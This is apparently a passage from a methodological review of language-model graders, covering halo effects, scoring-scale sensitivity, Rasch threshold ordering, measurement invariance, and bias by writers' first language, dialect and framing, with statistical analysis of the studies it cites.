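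They also found rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria, and infer that the graders could barely distinguish between the criteria. This is weaker evidence of halo than it looks, because the chatbots compared ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. OPT-125M's answers are likely to be less correct, less complete and worse written than GPT-4's, so even a grader without halo would produce high correlations. Halo should also make the overall verdict easy to predict from the sub-scores, but DeepSeek's verdicts were hard to predict from them. A better test would use answers written to be strong on some criteria and weak on others, such as accurate answers in clumsy prose.

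After the benchmark turned the verdicts into a ranking of chatbots, the sub-scores explained 99.8% of the variance. Feuer and colleagues argue that the ranking hides the uncertainty in the verdicts. The 99.8% figure is no evidence that individual verdicts follow the rubric, because averaging over hundreds of questions cancels many errors, and an equation with five weights can fit a dozen or so chatbots closely in any case.

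A more direct test is to reverse a criterion and see whether the verdict changes. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) did this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*. Only 17% to 32% of verdicts changed, but their grader was a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B.

### Two comparisons with human raters

Sunkavalli measured halo as the average residual correlation between sub-scores, and made two comparisons between models and people that gave opposite answers.

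The original plan was to compare the models' marks for the Portuguese essays with human raters' marks for two of the English tasks. The models averaged 0.26, ranging from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Nova 2 Lite. The human raters had values of 0.00 to 0.07 on one English task and 0.26 on the other, or 0.15 overall. The gap was slightly larger than the 0.10 threshold Sunkavalli had set in advance, so the models seemed to show more halo than the human raters.

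This comparison mixed different essays, languages and rubrics. Sunkavalli therefore had 11 language models score the English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and fitted one Rasch model per task to the human and language-model scores together.

| English task | Models, median | Models, range | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

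The human raters now seemed to show more halo than most of the models. Their values had risen from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59, even though their marks were the same and only the predicted scores had changed.

The likely reason is that different raters defined the quality of the essays in each comparison. With only two people in the Rasch model, each supplies half of the evidence about how good an essay is, so much of a rater's general impression counts as quality and does not appear in the residuals. When 11 language models are added, they supply most of the evidence. A person who likes an essay more than the models do then has positive residuals on every trait, which looks like halo even if the person is right. The first comparison therefore probably favoured the people and the second the models.

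Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and acknowledges running the second comparison only after seeing the result of the first. Estimating each essay's quality from a separate group of raters would be fairer to both sides.

### One request per criterion

Researchers who study human raters have long advised judging one criterion at a time, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) follows this advice for its model graders. Sunkavalli tested the advice with six of the cheaper models on 125 Portuguese essays. Requesting each of the five marks separately reduced the median residual correlation from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved. This comparison is more convincing than the comparisons with people because the same models marked the same essays both ways. However, separate marking takes five requests per essay instead of one.

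Less halo doesn't necessarily mean more accurate sub-scores, since adding random noise to each mark would also lower the correlation between them. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of model graders, measured accuracy with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to each kind of verdict. Across 12 models, judging each criterion in a separate request instead of all together lowered macro-F1 by 0.2 points when the graders gave only verdicts, and by 3.0 points when they also had to give reasons. Asking for reasons raised macro-F1 by 1.4 points when the grader judged all criteria together, but lowered it by 1.5 points when it judged them separately. Perhaps seeing the whole list helps a grader judge each criterion only on what it covers.

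Scoring each criterion in a separate request can also change a grader's severity. When Sachdeva and Boudol asked their hate speech questions one at a time, most models' severity changed by less than 0.2 logits, but MiniMax M2.5 shifted 0.63 logits toward labeling comments hateful. Feuer and colleagues found that judging criteria separately changed the scores a great deal, though the ranking of chatbots stayed largely the same. Anyone who switches to separate requests should therefore recalibrate the grader.

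### Comparing writers with themselves

Sub-scores used for feedback need to identify what a particular writer does well or badly. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (Bannò, Knill and Gales, 2026) tested this on 140 English essays, nearly all by Asian learners. Eighty trained raters had given each essay an overall score and scores on ten aspects of writing. The researchers kept the 12 raters whose scores fitted a Rasch model acceptably on every aspect, and combined their scores into a reference.

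Ordinary correlations were a poor guide to the quality of sub-scores. GPT-4.1's overall score, when it gave only that, correlated at 0.93 with the reference for complexity of language and at 0.91 with the reference for willingness to communicate. When the researchers asked it about those two aspects specifically, the correlations fell to 0.85 and 0.34. By this standard, copying the overall score into all ten sub-scores would be better than asking for each one. The reference may also contain some halo, because the human raters gave their overall score first.

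Bannò and colleagues therefore compare each sub-score with the same writer's average. They first standardise the scores on each aspect, so that zero is the group's average and one is a standard deviation above it. For aspect *i* they then calculate

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} z_j - z_i$$

Suppose a writer's standardised scores average 0.8 and the score for accuracy is 0.2. The difference, $\Delta_i$, is 0.6, so accuracy is a relative weakness for this writer, even though it is above the group's average. The researchers count an aspect as a weakness if $\Delta_i$ is at least one standard deviation of the differences for that aspect, and as a strength if it is at least that far below zero. A grader that gives each writer the same score on every aspect has differences of zero, so it identifies no strengths or weaknesses, however high its correlations.

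The results below are F0.5 scores out of 100, averaged over the ten aspects. This measure penalises false alarms more than missed cases, and guessing would score about 12.

| Grader | Weaknesses | Strengths |
|---|---|---|
| One human rater | 31.4 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 33.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.9 | 35.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 28.3 | 31.8 |

Bannò and colleagues conclude that models tend to be better than a single human rater at finding weaknesses, while people tend to be better at finding strengths. The averages only partly support this. Only GPT-4.1 beat the human rater on weaknesses, and Llama beat the human rater on strengths. With 140 essays, gaps of one or two points could easily be due to chance. Two human raters together did better on average than any of the models, but they had an advantage because they belonged to the group that produced the reference. All the scores are low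 enough that a student shouldn't rely on a profile from a single grader, human or model.

### How the response scale changes the score

Sub-scores and overall scores also depend on the numbers a grader may choose from. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, all allowing decimals. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which, unlike the Pearson correlation, falls if one side is consistently stricter. The intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on the 0–10 scale and 0.840 on the 0–100 scale.

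This only modestly supports using a 0–5 scale. The best scale was 0–100 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and 0–10 for rating chatbot answers from MT-Bench, but each task had just 25 items. The human raters also changed scales and agreed slightly less with one another on the 0–10 scale, so the models may not be the only cause of the dip.

Li and colleagues also converted all the scores to a range of 0 to 1 and compared each model's scores across scales. The average intraclass correlation was about 0.95 for toxicity but only 0.74 for MT-Bench answers. Some of the inconsistency must be run-to-run noise, since the models ran at temperature 1.

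Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, tested 16 scales with five recent models. The texts were 1,700 news sentences to score for political leaning, 5,000 film reviews for sentiment and 5,000 online comments for toxicity. The scales varied in length (3, 5, 11 or 21 points), in whether they allowed decimals, and in whether they included negative numbers. To compare scores from different scales, the researchers rescaled each one:

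$$z = \frac{\text{score} - \text{lowest possible score}}{\text{highest possible score} - \text{lowest possible score}}$$

They then compared pairs of scales that differed in one feature and checked whether each text stayed in the same third of the range (low, middle or high).

| What changed | Average shift in rescaled score | Texts that changed category |
|---|---|---|
| Decimals or whole numbers | 0.098 | 19.2% |
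| Length of the scale | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| With or without negative numbers | 0.085 | 20.3% |

Rounding explains part of the shift in scores between decimals and whole numbers. A grader restricted to three whole numbers can give only 0, 0.5 or 1 after rescaling. If the underlying scores were spread evenly, rounding alone would move them by 0.125 on average, and the observed shift on three-point scales was 0.146. On 21-point scales, however, rounding would account for only about 0.013 of the 0.078 shift. The rest must come from noise and from the models using decimal and whole-number scales differently.

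Toxicity scores were by far the most sensitive to the choice of scale, with 29% to 40% of comments changing category, compared with 8% to 10% of film reviews. The main problem was negative numbers. If a mildly toxic comment gets a 2, its rescaled score is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, which is in the lowest third, but 0.7 on a scale from −5 to +5, which is in the highest third. The models seem to have treated 0 as "not toxic" on both scales, although they were instructed to give non-toxic comments the lowest score available. On scales with decimals, the models put 47% to 52% of comments in the highest third when the scale included negative numbers, and 12% to 22% when it did not.

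The numbers on a scale can also affect how people rate. Jo and colleagues cite a 1991 survey experiment in which respondents chose the lower half of a scale less often when its numbers ran from −5 to +5 instead of 0 to 10. For qualities that range from absent to strong, such as toxicity, they recommend scales without negative numbers.

A detailed rubric barely changed the models' sensitivity to the scale, and more reasoning reduced the average shift by at most 0.016. A cutoff set on one scale therefore needs checking before it is converted to another. Jo and colleagues also advise repeating the main analysis with at least one alternative scale.

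### Categories that do not form an ordered scale

Even when a scale stays the same, its middle categories may not work as intended. The Rasch model's thresholds should rise from one category to the next, so that each category is the most likely choice over some range of the trait being measured. If a threshold is lower than the one before it, the thresholds are disordered.

Suppose a question offers "disagree", "neither" and "agree", and a comment lies exactly in the middle of the scale. The Rasch model gives these probabilities:

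| Thresholds | Disagree | Neither | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and +1 (ordered) | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| +1 and −1 (disordered) | 42% | 16% | 42% |

With the disordered thresholds, "neither" is the least likely answer for the comment it should suit best, and it is never the most likely answer for any comment. More hateful comments still get higher scores on average, so the question can help rank comments, but a 2 on a scale from 1 to 3 no longer identifies a distinct middle level.

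Sachdeva and Boudol found that the models' thresholds were in order for the questions on sentiment, respect, humiliation, and attacking or defending a group. The questions on insult and on a group's status each had one step out of order. The thresholds for dehumanisation, violence and genocide had no consistent order.

The models had nevertheless agreed well with one another on violence, almost as well on dehumanisation (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.723), and less well on genocide (0.547). This can happen if graders treat a question as a choice between yes and no, because agreement statistics mostly measure whether answers match, whatever the categories mean. Models can then agree on which comments call for violence without using "neither agree nor disagree" consistently.

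The usual remedy is to merge neighbouring categories until the thresholds are in order. The hate speech scale already had merged categories for human raters, with two answers each for the questions on status, dehumanisation, violence and genocide, and three instead of five for humiliation. The models, however, used all five humiliation answers in order. The categories that work for people may therefore differ from those that work for models, so a user who adopts a human rating scale should check the thresholds again with the model's own scores.

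## Whether scores mean the same across raters, wordings and groups of writers

A rating scale that works for people may work differently for models, as the disordered thresholds on the hate speech questions suggest. It can also work differently when an instruction is reworded, or for different groups of writers. Psychometricians say a scale has measurement invariance when texts of equal quality have the same chance of each score, regardless of who rates them, how the questions are worded or who wrote them. Without it, a 4 for one group does not mean the same as a 4 for another, even if the grader is highly reliable.

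### The definition and its levels

The standard definition appears in Meredith (1993), *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*:

$$F(x \mid w, v) = F(x \mid w)$$

Here *x* is the observed score, *w* is the trait, *v* is the group, and *F* is the probability of a score no higher than *x*. Once we know how good an essay is, also knowing that its writer grew up speaking Korean should not help us predict its score. The groups may still differ in average quality, because the definition rules out only differences between groups in the scores of equally good essays.

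Scores can mean different things for two groups even when the grader's errors average zero for both. Suppose the pass mark is 4 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 points for one group and 1.0 for the other. Of the essays that deserve a 3.5, about 16% pass in the first group and 31% in the second. Of those that deserve a 4.5, 84% pass in the first group and 69% in the second, which puts good writers in the second group at a disadvantage. Meredith therefore requires equal variances even in a weaker version of the definition.

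Nobody can observe the trait directly, so researchers usually test invariance through sub-scores. Wu, Li and Zumbo (2007), in *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance*, explain the method with an equation that, for a single trait, amounts to

$$y_{ij} = a_j + b_j q_i + r_{ij}$$

The equation is $y_{ij} = a_j + b_j q_i + r_{ij}$, where $y_{ij}$ is the mark for essay *i* on criterion *j* and $q_i$ is the essay's quality. The intercept $a_j$ is the expected mark when quality is zero, the loading $b_j$ is the number of points the mark rises for each extra unit of quality, and $r_{ij}$ is the remainder. Analysts fit the equation in both groups, then constrain more and more of its parts to be equal across the groups, checking each time whether it still fits.

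| Equal in both groups | Example of a failure | Comparison it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Grammar and argument reflect one quality in one group and two separate qualities in the other | Whether the criteria measure the same set of qualities, but not how much of them each group has |
| Structure and loadings | An extra unit of quality adds a point for grammar in one group and half a point in the other | How widely quality varies, and how it relates to other variables |
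| Structure, loadings and intercepts | Equally good essays get half a point less for grammar in one group | Average quality |
| All of these and the residual variances | Grammar marks are noisier in one group | Individual scores, for example against a pass mark |

The rules for loadings and intercepts are common practice well beyond education. *Societal individualism–collectivism and uncertainty avoidance as cultural moderators*, a study of strain at work, sets out the same rules. Meredith argues that fairness also requires the last level, and Wu and colleagues agree, but applied researchers have often stopped before reaching it. Wu and colleagues cite a review in which 99% of studies tested the loadings but only 12% tested the intercepts, even though comparisons of averages depend on the intercepts.

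The test can detect a grader that is unfair to one group on a particular criterion, such as grammar, but not one that is equally unfair on every criterion. If a grader takes half a point off every criterion for one group, and all the loadings are equal, the equation still fits well with equal intercepts and a lower average quality for that group.

### Estimating differential rater functioning

Differential rater functioning is a grader's being stricter or more lenient towards one group of texts than its general severity predicts. To estimate it, analysts add one term to the many-facet Rasch model:

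$$\ln \frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_t - \delta_i - \lambda_g - \tau_k - \beta_{gm}$$

The new term, $\beta_{gm}$, is the extra severity of grader *g* towards group *m*. Statisticians call it an interaction because it is specific to a pairing of grader and group. If it is 0.5, the grader's odds of giving a text from that group the higher of two neighbouring scores are lower by a factor of 1.65 than its general severity implies ($e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$). Another way to check for such a difference is to estimate the grader's severity separately in each condition and compare the two values.

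Engelhard (2008), in *Differential Rater Functioning*, describes Rater 108, who marked an American exam in English literature. The rater's fit statistics looked normal, with infit and outfit values of 1.1. But the rater gave nine male students an average of 5.33 when the Rasch model predicted 4.56, and 23 female students an average of 4.83 when it predicted 5.13. The difference in severity was statistically significant.

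The two deviations cancel out (9 × 0.77 and 23 × 0.30 are both about 6.9) because the rater's general severity already accounts for their average over all 32 essays. The analysis can therefore show that Rater 108 treated the two groups differently, but not whether the rater was too generous to the men or too strict with the women. If all the raters had favoured men equally, the predictions would have included that bias and no rater would have stood out.

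Engelhard also advises caution about routine corrections. Rater 108 scored 13 of the 23 women's essays below the prediction, so a bonus for every woman would also raise the scores of the ten who were not scored below it.

### Separate scales for people and models

Sachdeva and Boudol compared their nine models with two sets of human ratings. One covers 70 social media comments, each with more than 200 ratings. The other covers 5,990 comments, each with at least four raters, most of whom agreed on which group the comment was about.

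The researchers first built a hate speech scale from the models' answers alone and compared it with the scale built from human answers. The two scales put the 5,990 comments in much the same order (rank correlation 0.916), but the positions of the ten questions matched less well. When the researchers lined up the scales at the question on sentiment, the questions on respect, insult and attack had similar spacing on both. The questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further up the models' scale, so a comment had to be considerably more hateful before the models would agree with them. The overall question on hate speech was lower on the models' scale than on the human one.

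In one comment, somebody swore at an immigrant and told them to learn the language. About 65% of people called this dehumanising, but only two of the nine models (22%) did. Another comment described violence against disabled people. About 88% of both people and models said it called for violence, but 75% of people said it called for killing a large group, compared with only one model.

Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models read the severe questions more literally than people do. They also think that models tend to call a comment hate speech whenever negative language appears near the name of a group, perhaps because of safety training. The literal reading isn't necessarily worse. If a question asks about the deliberate killing of many people, a model that answers "no" for a comment about assault may be following the question more closely than the human raters did.

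A platform that wants moderators to see the most hateful comments first needs only a ranking, and the models' ranking would work fairly well. But the platform can't use the ranking to count how many comments call for violence, because that count depends on how hateful a comment must be before a rater answers "yes". It also can't use the ranking to determine whether hate speech fell in the month when it replaced its human raters with a model.

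Even the ranking of comments is less reliable at the top than the correlation of 0.916 suggests. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, a correlation that high still leaves about 27% of the comments in the most hateful tenth on one scale outside the most hateful tenth on the other. Noise in the human scores must cause some of this mismatch, since many comments had only a few raters.

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared human and language-model ratings of 1,600 news summaries. Three experts and five crowd workers had rated the summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. Seventeen small downloadable language models, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, rated the same summaries. The researchers fitted one Rasch model to the human ratings and another to the language models' ratings. The two estimates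 of each summary's quality correlated at only 0.37.

Noise explains little of this gap. The estimates had reliabilities of 0.86 and 0.95, so the usual correction for unreliability would raise the correlation only to about 0.41. Leaving out the models with fewer than 7 billion parameters raised the uncorrected correlation to 0.41, and leaving out the crowd workers too raised it to 0.69. The choice of human raters therefore mattered far more than the choice of models, and anyone who claims that a model agrees with "human judgment" needs to specify which humans. The remaining gap, from 0.69 to 0.916, may come from the weaker models, or from the texts, since news summaries differ less in quality than online comments differ in hatefulness.

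Cong and colleagues also asked whether people and language models find the same cases hard to judge. For each summary and criterion, they measured "residual hardness", which is how far the ratings typically were from the Rasch model's predictions. The human and language model values had a rank correlation of 0.09. They conclude that agreement about quality does not imply agreement about which cases are difficult. That may be true, but an average over eight human ratings, or three in the comparison with experts, is noisy enough that two halves of the human panel might not agree well either.

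Small models seem to be particularly weak at checking a summary against its source, so those judgments are the ones to send to a person first. If a judgment counts as hard when its difficulty is above its panel's overall median, 75% of the judgments on factual consistency were hard for the models, compared with 51% for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%.

### Models on the human scale

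On the human scale, all nine models were less severe than the median human rater, meaning they were less reluctant to choose the more hateful answers, though by very different amounts. Sachdeva and Boudol estimated these severities from the 70 comments with many human ratings. The capability index is from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models.

| Model | Severity in logits | Capability index | Significantly more severe with questions reversed |
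|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.18 | 47.9 | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.26 | 57.2 | No |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.40 | 41.9 | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.43 | 46.8 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.49 | 46.5 | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.54 | 51.5 | No |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.71 | 38.6 | Yes |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.76 | 33.3 | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.27 | 14.5 | Yes |

Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were about three times those of GPT-5.4. Across a wider set of 33 models, severity correlated at 0.52 with the capability index, so more capable models tended to be closer to people. The researchers suggest several reasons, including changes in training over time and the spread of models that reason before they answer. The correlation can't show which of these is responsible, and it leaves nearly three quarters of the variation in severity unexplained.

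A model's severity also varies by question, so a single severity estimate per model is too simple. When Sachdeva and Boudol added an interaction term for each pairing of model and question, 30 of the 90 terms were significant. Every model was more likely to answer "yes" to the overall hate speech question than its general severity predicted, and most were less likely than predicted to answer "yes" on dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Shifting all of a model's answers by the same amount would therefore correct its answers to one kind of question and make its answers to the other worse.

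The last column of the table comes from an experiment on wording. The researchers ran the survey again with the questions in reverse order, so that it began with genocide instead of sentiment. Most models became less likely to choose hateful answers. The change was significant for the four models with the lowest capability scores, whose odds of choosing the more hateful answer fell by a factor of 1.31 (MiniMax) to 1.84 (GPT-OSS).

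The second version didn't fully reverse the question order, because the questions on attacking or defending a group and on hate speech overall stayed at the end. It also dropped an example explaining what dehumanising means. Order is still the most obvious cause, since it was by far the largest change, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

In their final analysis, Sachdeva and Boudol estimated how much each of the nine models' severity changed depending on which of 14 groups a comment targeted. Of the 126 resulting interaction terms, 82 were significant. Chance would produce about 13 even at the lenient 10% level, so the models' severity clearly varied with the target.

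All nine models judged comments about Muslims more hateful than predicted from the human scale and each model's general severity, and most did the same for comments about Jewish people. They generally judged comments about gay people less hateful than predicted. The more capable models mostly judged comments about Black people less hateful than predicted, while the less capable models all judged them more hateful. Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1 had the most significant terms.

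These terms measure departures from human ratings, which may be biased. If the human raters underestimated hatred of Muslims, a fair model would show the same pattern. Such bias is plausible, because earlier research found that people label comments differently when the target is a group they belong to.

Apparent differences in how models treat target groups may also reflect the kinds of comments each group receives. Models tend not to label comments as calls for violence. If comments about one group are more often violent, the models' ratings will seem lenient towards attacks on that group even if the target has no effect on them. The researchers estimated the effects of questions and targets in separate analyses, so they can't rule this out. Changing only the group's name in otherwise identical comments would test the target's effect more directly.

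### Why groups of writers get different averages

The same difficulty arises with groups of writers. Suppose a model scores English learners 0.6 points lower than other pupils on average, and human raters score them 0.5 points lower. All three rows below are consistent with those results. The numbers are invented.

| Real gap in quality | Added by human raters | Added by the model | Human gap | Model gap |
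|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

In the first row, the human raters are fair and the model is slightly biased. In the second, both are biased against English learners, and bias accounts for half of the model's gap. In the third, the model is fair and the human raters are a little generous. Comparing the two gaps shows only that they differ by 0.1.

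A common check for bias compares writers from two groups who got the same human score, but noise in that score can make an unbiased model look biased. Suppose one group averages 3 and the other 4, and human scores within each group have a reliability of 0.7. Among essays with a human score of 3.5, random error has, on average, raised the scores in the first group and lowered them in the second, so their true scores average 3.35 and 3.65. A model that gave every essay its true score would therefore appear to be biased by 0.3 points against the first group. Meredith's definition avoids this problem by comparing writers who are equal on the trait itself, but it is hard to apply because nobody can observe the trait.

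### First language in 12,100 TOEFL essays

The largest study of writers' first languages is Gayed (2026), *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*. It uses essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, with 1,100 from each of 11 language groups. Gayed scored them with Google's Gemma 3 27B after training it further on 480 human-scored essays about other topics. The public collection gives only a low, medium or high band for each essay, not the original marks. The model put 78% of the essays in the right band, with a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.70.

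Gayed compared the model's scores, which ran up to 5 in half-point steps, among essays that human raters had placed in the same band. Speakers of European languages (French, German, Italian and Spanish) scored higher than speakers of East Asian languages (Chinese, Japanese and Korean). The gap was 0.21 points among low-band essays, 0.33 among medium-band essays and 0.30 among high-band ones. German speakers scored 0.55 within-band standard deviations above average, and Japanese and Korean speakers 0.34 below. The model placed 51% of the European group's low-band essays in the medium band, but only 34% of the East Asian group's.

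The number of training essays from each language group doesn't seem to explain the difference in scores. Korean and Spanish speakers had written almost the same number (56 and 52), but the model scored Korean speakers below average and Spanish speakers above it.

Gayed leaves open whether the remaining explanation is bias or real differences within the bands. The shares of essays in each band suggest that real differences matter a lot. In the European groups, 43% of essays were in the high band and 7% in the low band, compared with 22% and 15% in the East Asian groups. Essays from the stronger groups probably also rank higher within each band.

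As a rough estimate, if human scores are normally distributed in each region and have a reliability of 0.8, a grader that gave every essay its true score would show gaps of about 0.11, 0.17 and 0.27 points in the low, medium and high bands. That is about half of the gap Gayed found in the low and medium bands and most of the gap in the high band. The rest would be a bias of up to about 0.16 points, though different assumptions would change this figure.

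Gayed finds some support in a 2025 study by Liu, Qi and Lu, in which a version of GPT-3.5 also overrated German speakers the most. But that study used essays from the same collection, so the same real differences could have produced both results. The original marks, or a second human rating of a sample, would settle much of the question.

The direction of such gaps may also depend on the scoring system. According to The Hechinger Report, researchers at ETS, which runs TOEFL, found that ChatGPT was biased against Asian American writers. E-rater, an older ETS program, had tended to give TOEFL essays from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher marks than human raters did. The two findings don't contradict each other, since they concern different groups of writers, but bias in one system is a poor guide to bias in another.

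### English learners in American schools

In *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the gap between English learners and other pupils in machine scores with the same gap in human scores. They trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to mark short answers in a Californian science test from 0 to 2. On the questions with about 30,000 answers from English learners, the median gap was 0.54 points both in the human scores and in those of a model trained on the natural mix of pupils.

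On questions with only about 200 answers from English learners, training on those answers alone reduced the gap from 0.49 to 0.14, but the model's median accuracy was only 54%, compared with 76% for a model trained on the natural mix. The smaller gap is weak evidence of fairness, because scores that barely track the quality of the answers will show a small gap between any two groups. Reports of a gap should therefore always include the accuracy of the scores.

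A model that matches the gap between groups in human scores can still be unfair if the human scores are. Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 study of a writing test in which the scoring system reproduced biases already present in the human scores.

Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, compared three current language models with PEG, a conventional scoring program that uses more than 800 features of the text. They used 541 essays by American third and fourth graders, about 40% of them English learners. The models received a rubric, a description of the pupils and five scored examples. The table shows agreement with a human rater, measured by quadratically weighted kappa.

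| Grader | English learners | Other pupils |
|---|---|---|
| PEG | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.54 | 0.63 |

Huang and Wilson take these figures to show that all four systems score English learners less consistently, but this is doubtful for at least GPT-4o. Its average squared error was almost the same for the two groups, and when a grader's errors are the same size in both groups, its kappa is lower in the group whose essays differ less from one another. Only PEG had significantly larger squared errors for English learners.

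A third measure seemed to count against the models. Huang and Wilson predicted the difference between the machine's score and the human score, first from the human score alone and then with the pupil's group added. Adding the group explained another 0.9% to 1.6% of the variance for the three models, which was statistically significant, and 0.6% for PEG, which was not.

The researchers conclude that subtle disparities remain after allowing for proficiency. But the measure doesn't show which group benefits, and the human score is a noisy measure of proficiency. If the English learners wrote weaker essays on average, noise in the human scores could alone produce such disparities. The study gives more reason to worry about PEG's accuracy with English learners than about bias in the three models.

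### Altered essays and dialect

Experimenters can avoid the problem of real differences between groups by giving one essay the language features of another group. Meng, Karumbaiah and colleagues did this in *Identifying Biases in Large Language Model Assessment of Linguistically Diverse Texts* (2025), using 5,875 essays by American pupils. A program added spelling errors, replaced English nouns with Spanish ones, replaced words with similar Spanish words ("océano" for "ocean"), or mixed the two languages within phrases. It made each change to 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the words or phrases where the change was possible. GPT-4o was then told to ignore language errors and grade the content from 0 to 100.

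The researchers also had GPT-4o score every original essay twice, to see how much scores move when nothing changes. Relative to this baseline, every kind of alteration lowered scores on average, and heavier alterations generally lowered them more. In the quarter of essays with the lowest first scores, most altered essays still scored higher than the originals had the first time. This is regression to the mean, since the unaltered essays in that quarter rose by more when they were rescored.

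Spelling errors had the largest effect, but the program could misspell any word and could replace only some words with Spanish, so an essay with 20% spelling errors had more altered words than one with 20% Spanish nouns. The alterations also made scores less predictable in nearly every case. After the program replaced 40% of the eligible words with similar Spanish ones, one weak essay rose from 15 to 60 and another fell from 45 to 0. These are among the most extreme cases, and each altered essay had only one score, so some of the change is ordinary noise.

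The lower scores count as bias here because the instruction excluded language from the trait being scored. A grader using an ordinary writing rubric should take marks off for spelling errors. Real bilingual pupils also don't switch languages at random, and a text that a program has altered in 80% of the possible places may be harder to follow than anything they would write.

Artificial text is also a problem in research on dialect. According to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), most tests create African American English by automatically converting standard American English, which understates the effects of real dialect. Given one real tweet as context, five of six models preferred a continuation in standard English to an equally valid one in dialect.

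*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) tested how models judge the traits of people who tweet in African American English. The models were biased against these tweets when they judged each one alone, and more biased when they compared it with a standard English tweet. Naming the dialect also made the bias stronger. The effect of comparison matters for users who ask a model to choose the better of two texts.

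A third result is in the opposite direction. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) tested reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. With one exception, the reward models gave higher scores to words and word parts found only in dialect text than to those found only in standard text. But the score for a word on its own is weak evidence of the score for a whole answer.

Grading an essay differs from preferring a continuation, judging a writer's character or scoring a single word. To estimate how dialect affects grades, researchers would need real essays by dialect speakers and scores from people who know the dialect well enough to tell its grammar from mistakes.

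## How the effect of tone and framing can be separated from quality

A program can add spelling errors to an essay without changing its ideas, so the effect of the errors on the score is fairly easy to measure. The effect of tone is harder to measure because tone tends to vary with quality in ordinary texts. A researcher with strong results has reason to write confidently, and someone who writes carefully has often done the experiments carefully too. Suppose a model grader gives papers in a confident tone an average of 6.5 out of 10 and papers in a hesitant tone 5.5. The gap could come from tone, better research, or both.

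The effect of tone is the amount by which a paper's score would change if its tone changed and nothing else did:

$$\text{effect of tone} = \text{average of } [\text{score}(\text{paper, confident}) - \text{score}(\text{same paper, hesitant})]$$

Each text normally exists in only one version, so its score can't be compared with the score of the same text in a different tone. Comparing different texts doesn't solve this, because they can also differ in quality. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a collection in which negative texts also contain more typos. The negative texts will then score lower even if the grader ignores whether a text is positive or negative.

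### Tone, framing and instructions

Tone is part of the text. Framing is information that comes with a particular text, such as the author's name, an earlier grade or a remark that the work is probably good. It differs from the grading instruction, which is the same for every text. The distinction between tone and framing matters because a user can delete an author's name before grading but can't delete the tone.

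Framing is the easiest of these to study because the text stays the same. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models judge 4,800 statements, either with no source or with a label attributing the statement to another model or to a person of a stated nationality. The models agreed closely without labels but much less with them, a drop that differences in content cannot explain.

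Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested the effect of an earlier grade on 20 fixed texts. Eight models graded each text alone, with a note calling it a revision, and with that note plus an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers drew the previous score at random from below the pass mark, so it carried no information about the text, but seven of the eight models still gave lower average scores when shown it. Because the attempt number and the score were added together, comparing this condition with the revision note alone doesn't isolate the effect of the score. Every previous score was also a failing one, so the experiment didn't test whether a high score would raise grades.

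Changes to the instruction can also shift scores even when the text stays the same. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found this for changes to the reference answer, the score labels and the order of the rubric's descriptions. Yagubyan suggests treating the model and its instruction together as the grader. An experiment on tone should therefore keep the instruction fixed, and its result holds for that instruction.

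### Regression on measured features

When only ordinary texts are available, a researcher can measure some feature of each text and test whether the model's scores rise with it more than human scores do. Kishore does this for length in the simulated requests to a professor, using

$$M_t - H_t = a + b L_t + e_t$$

Here $M_t$ is the average model score for text *t*, $H_t$ is the average of three human scores, and $L_t$ is the text's length in standard deviations from the mean. The slope *b* was 0.23 points, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.32. A request one standard deviation (9.5 words) longer than average therefore gained 0.23 points more from the models than from people. This difference did not show up in the usual checks, where the average model scores correlated at 0.88 with the human ones and had almost the same mean.

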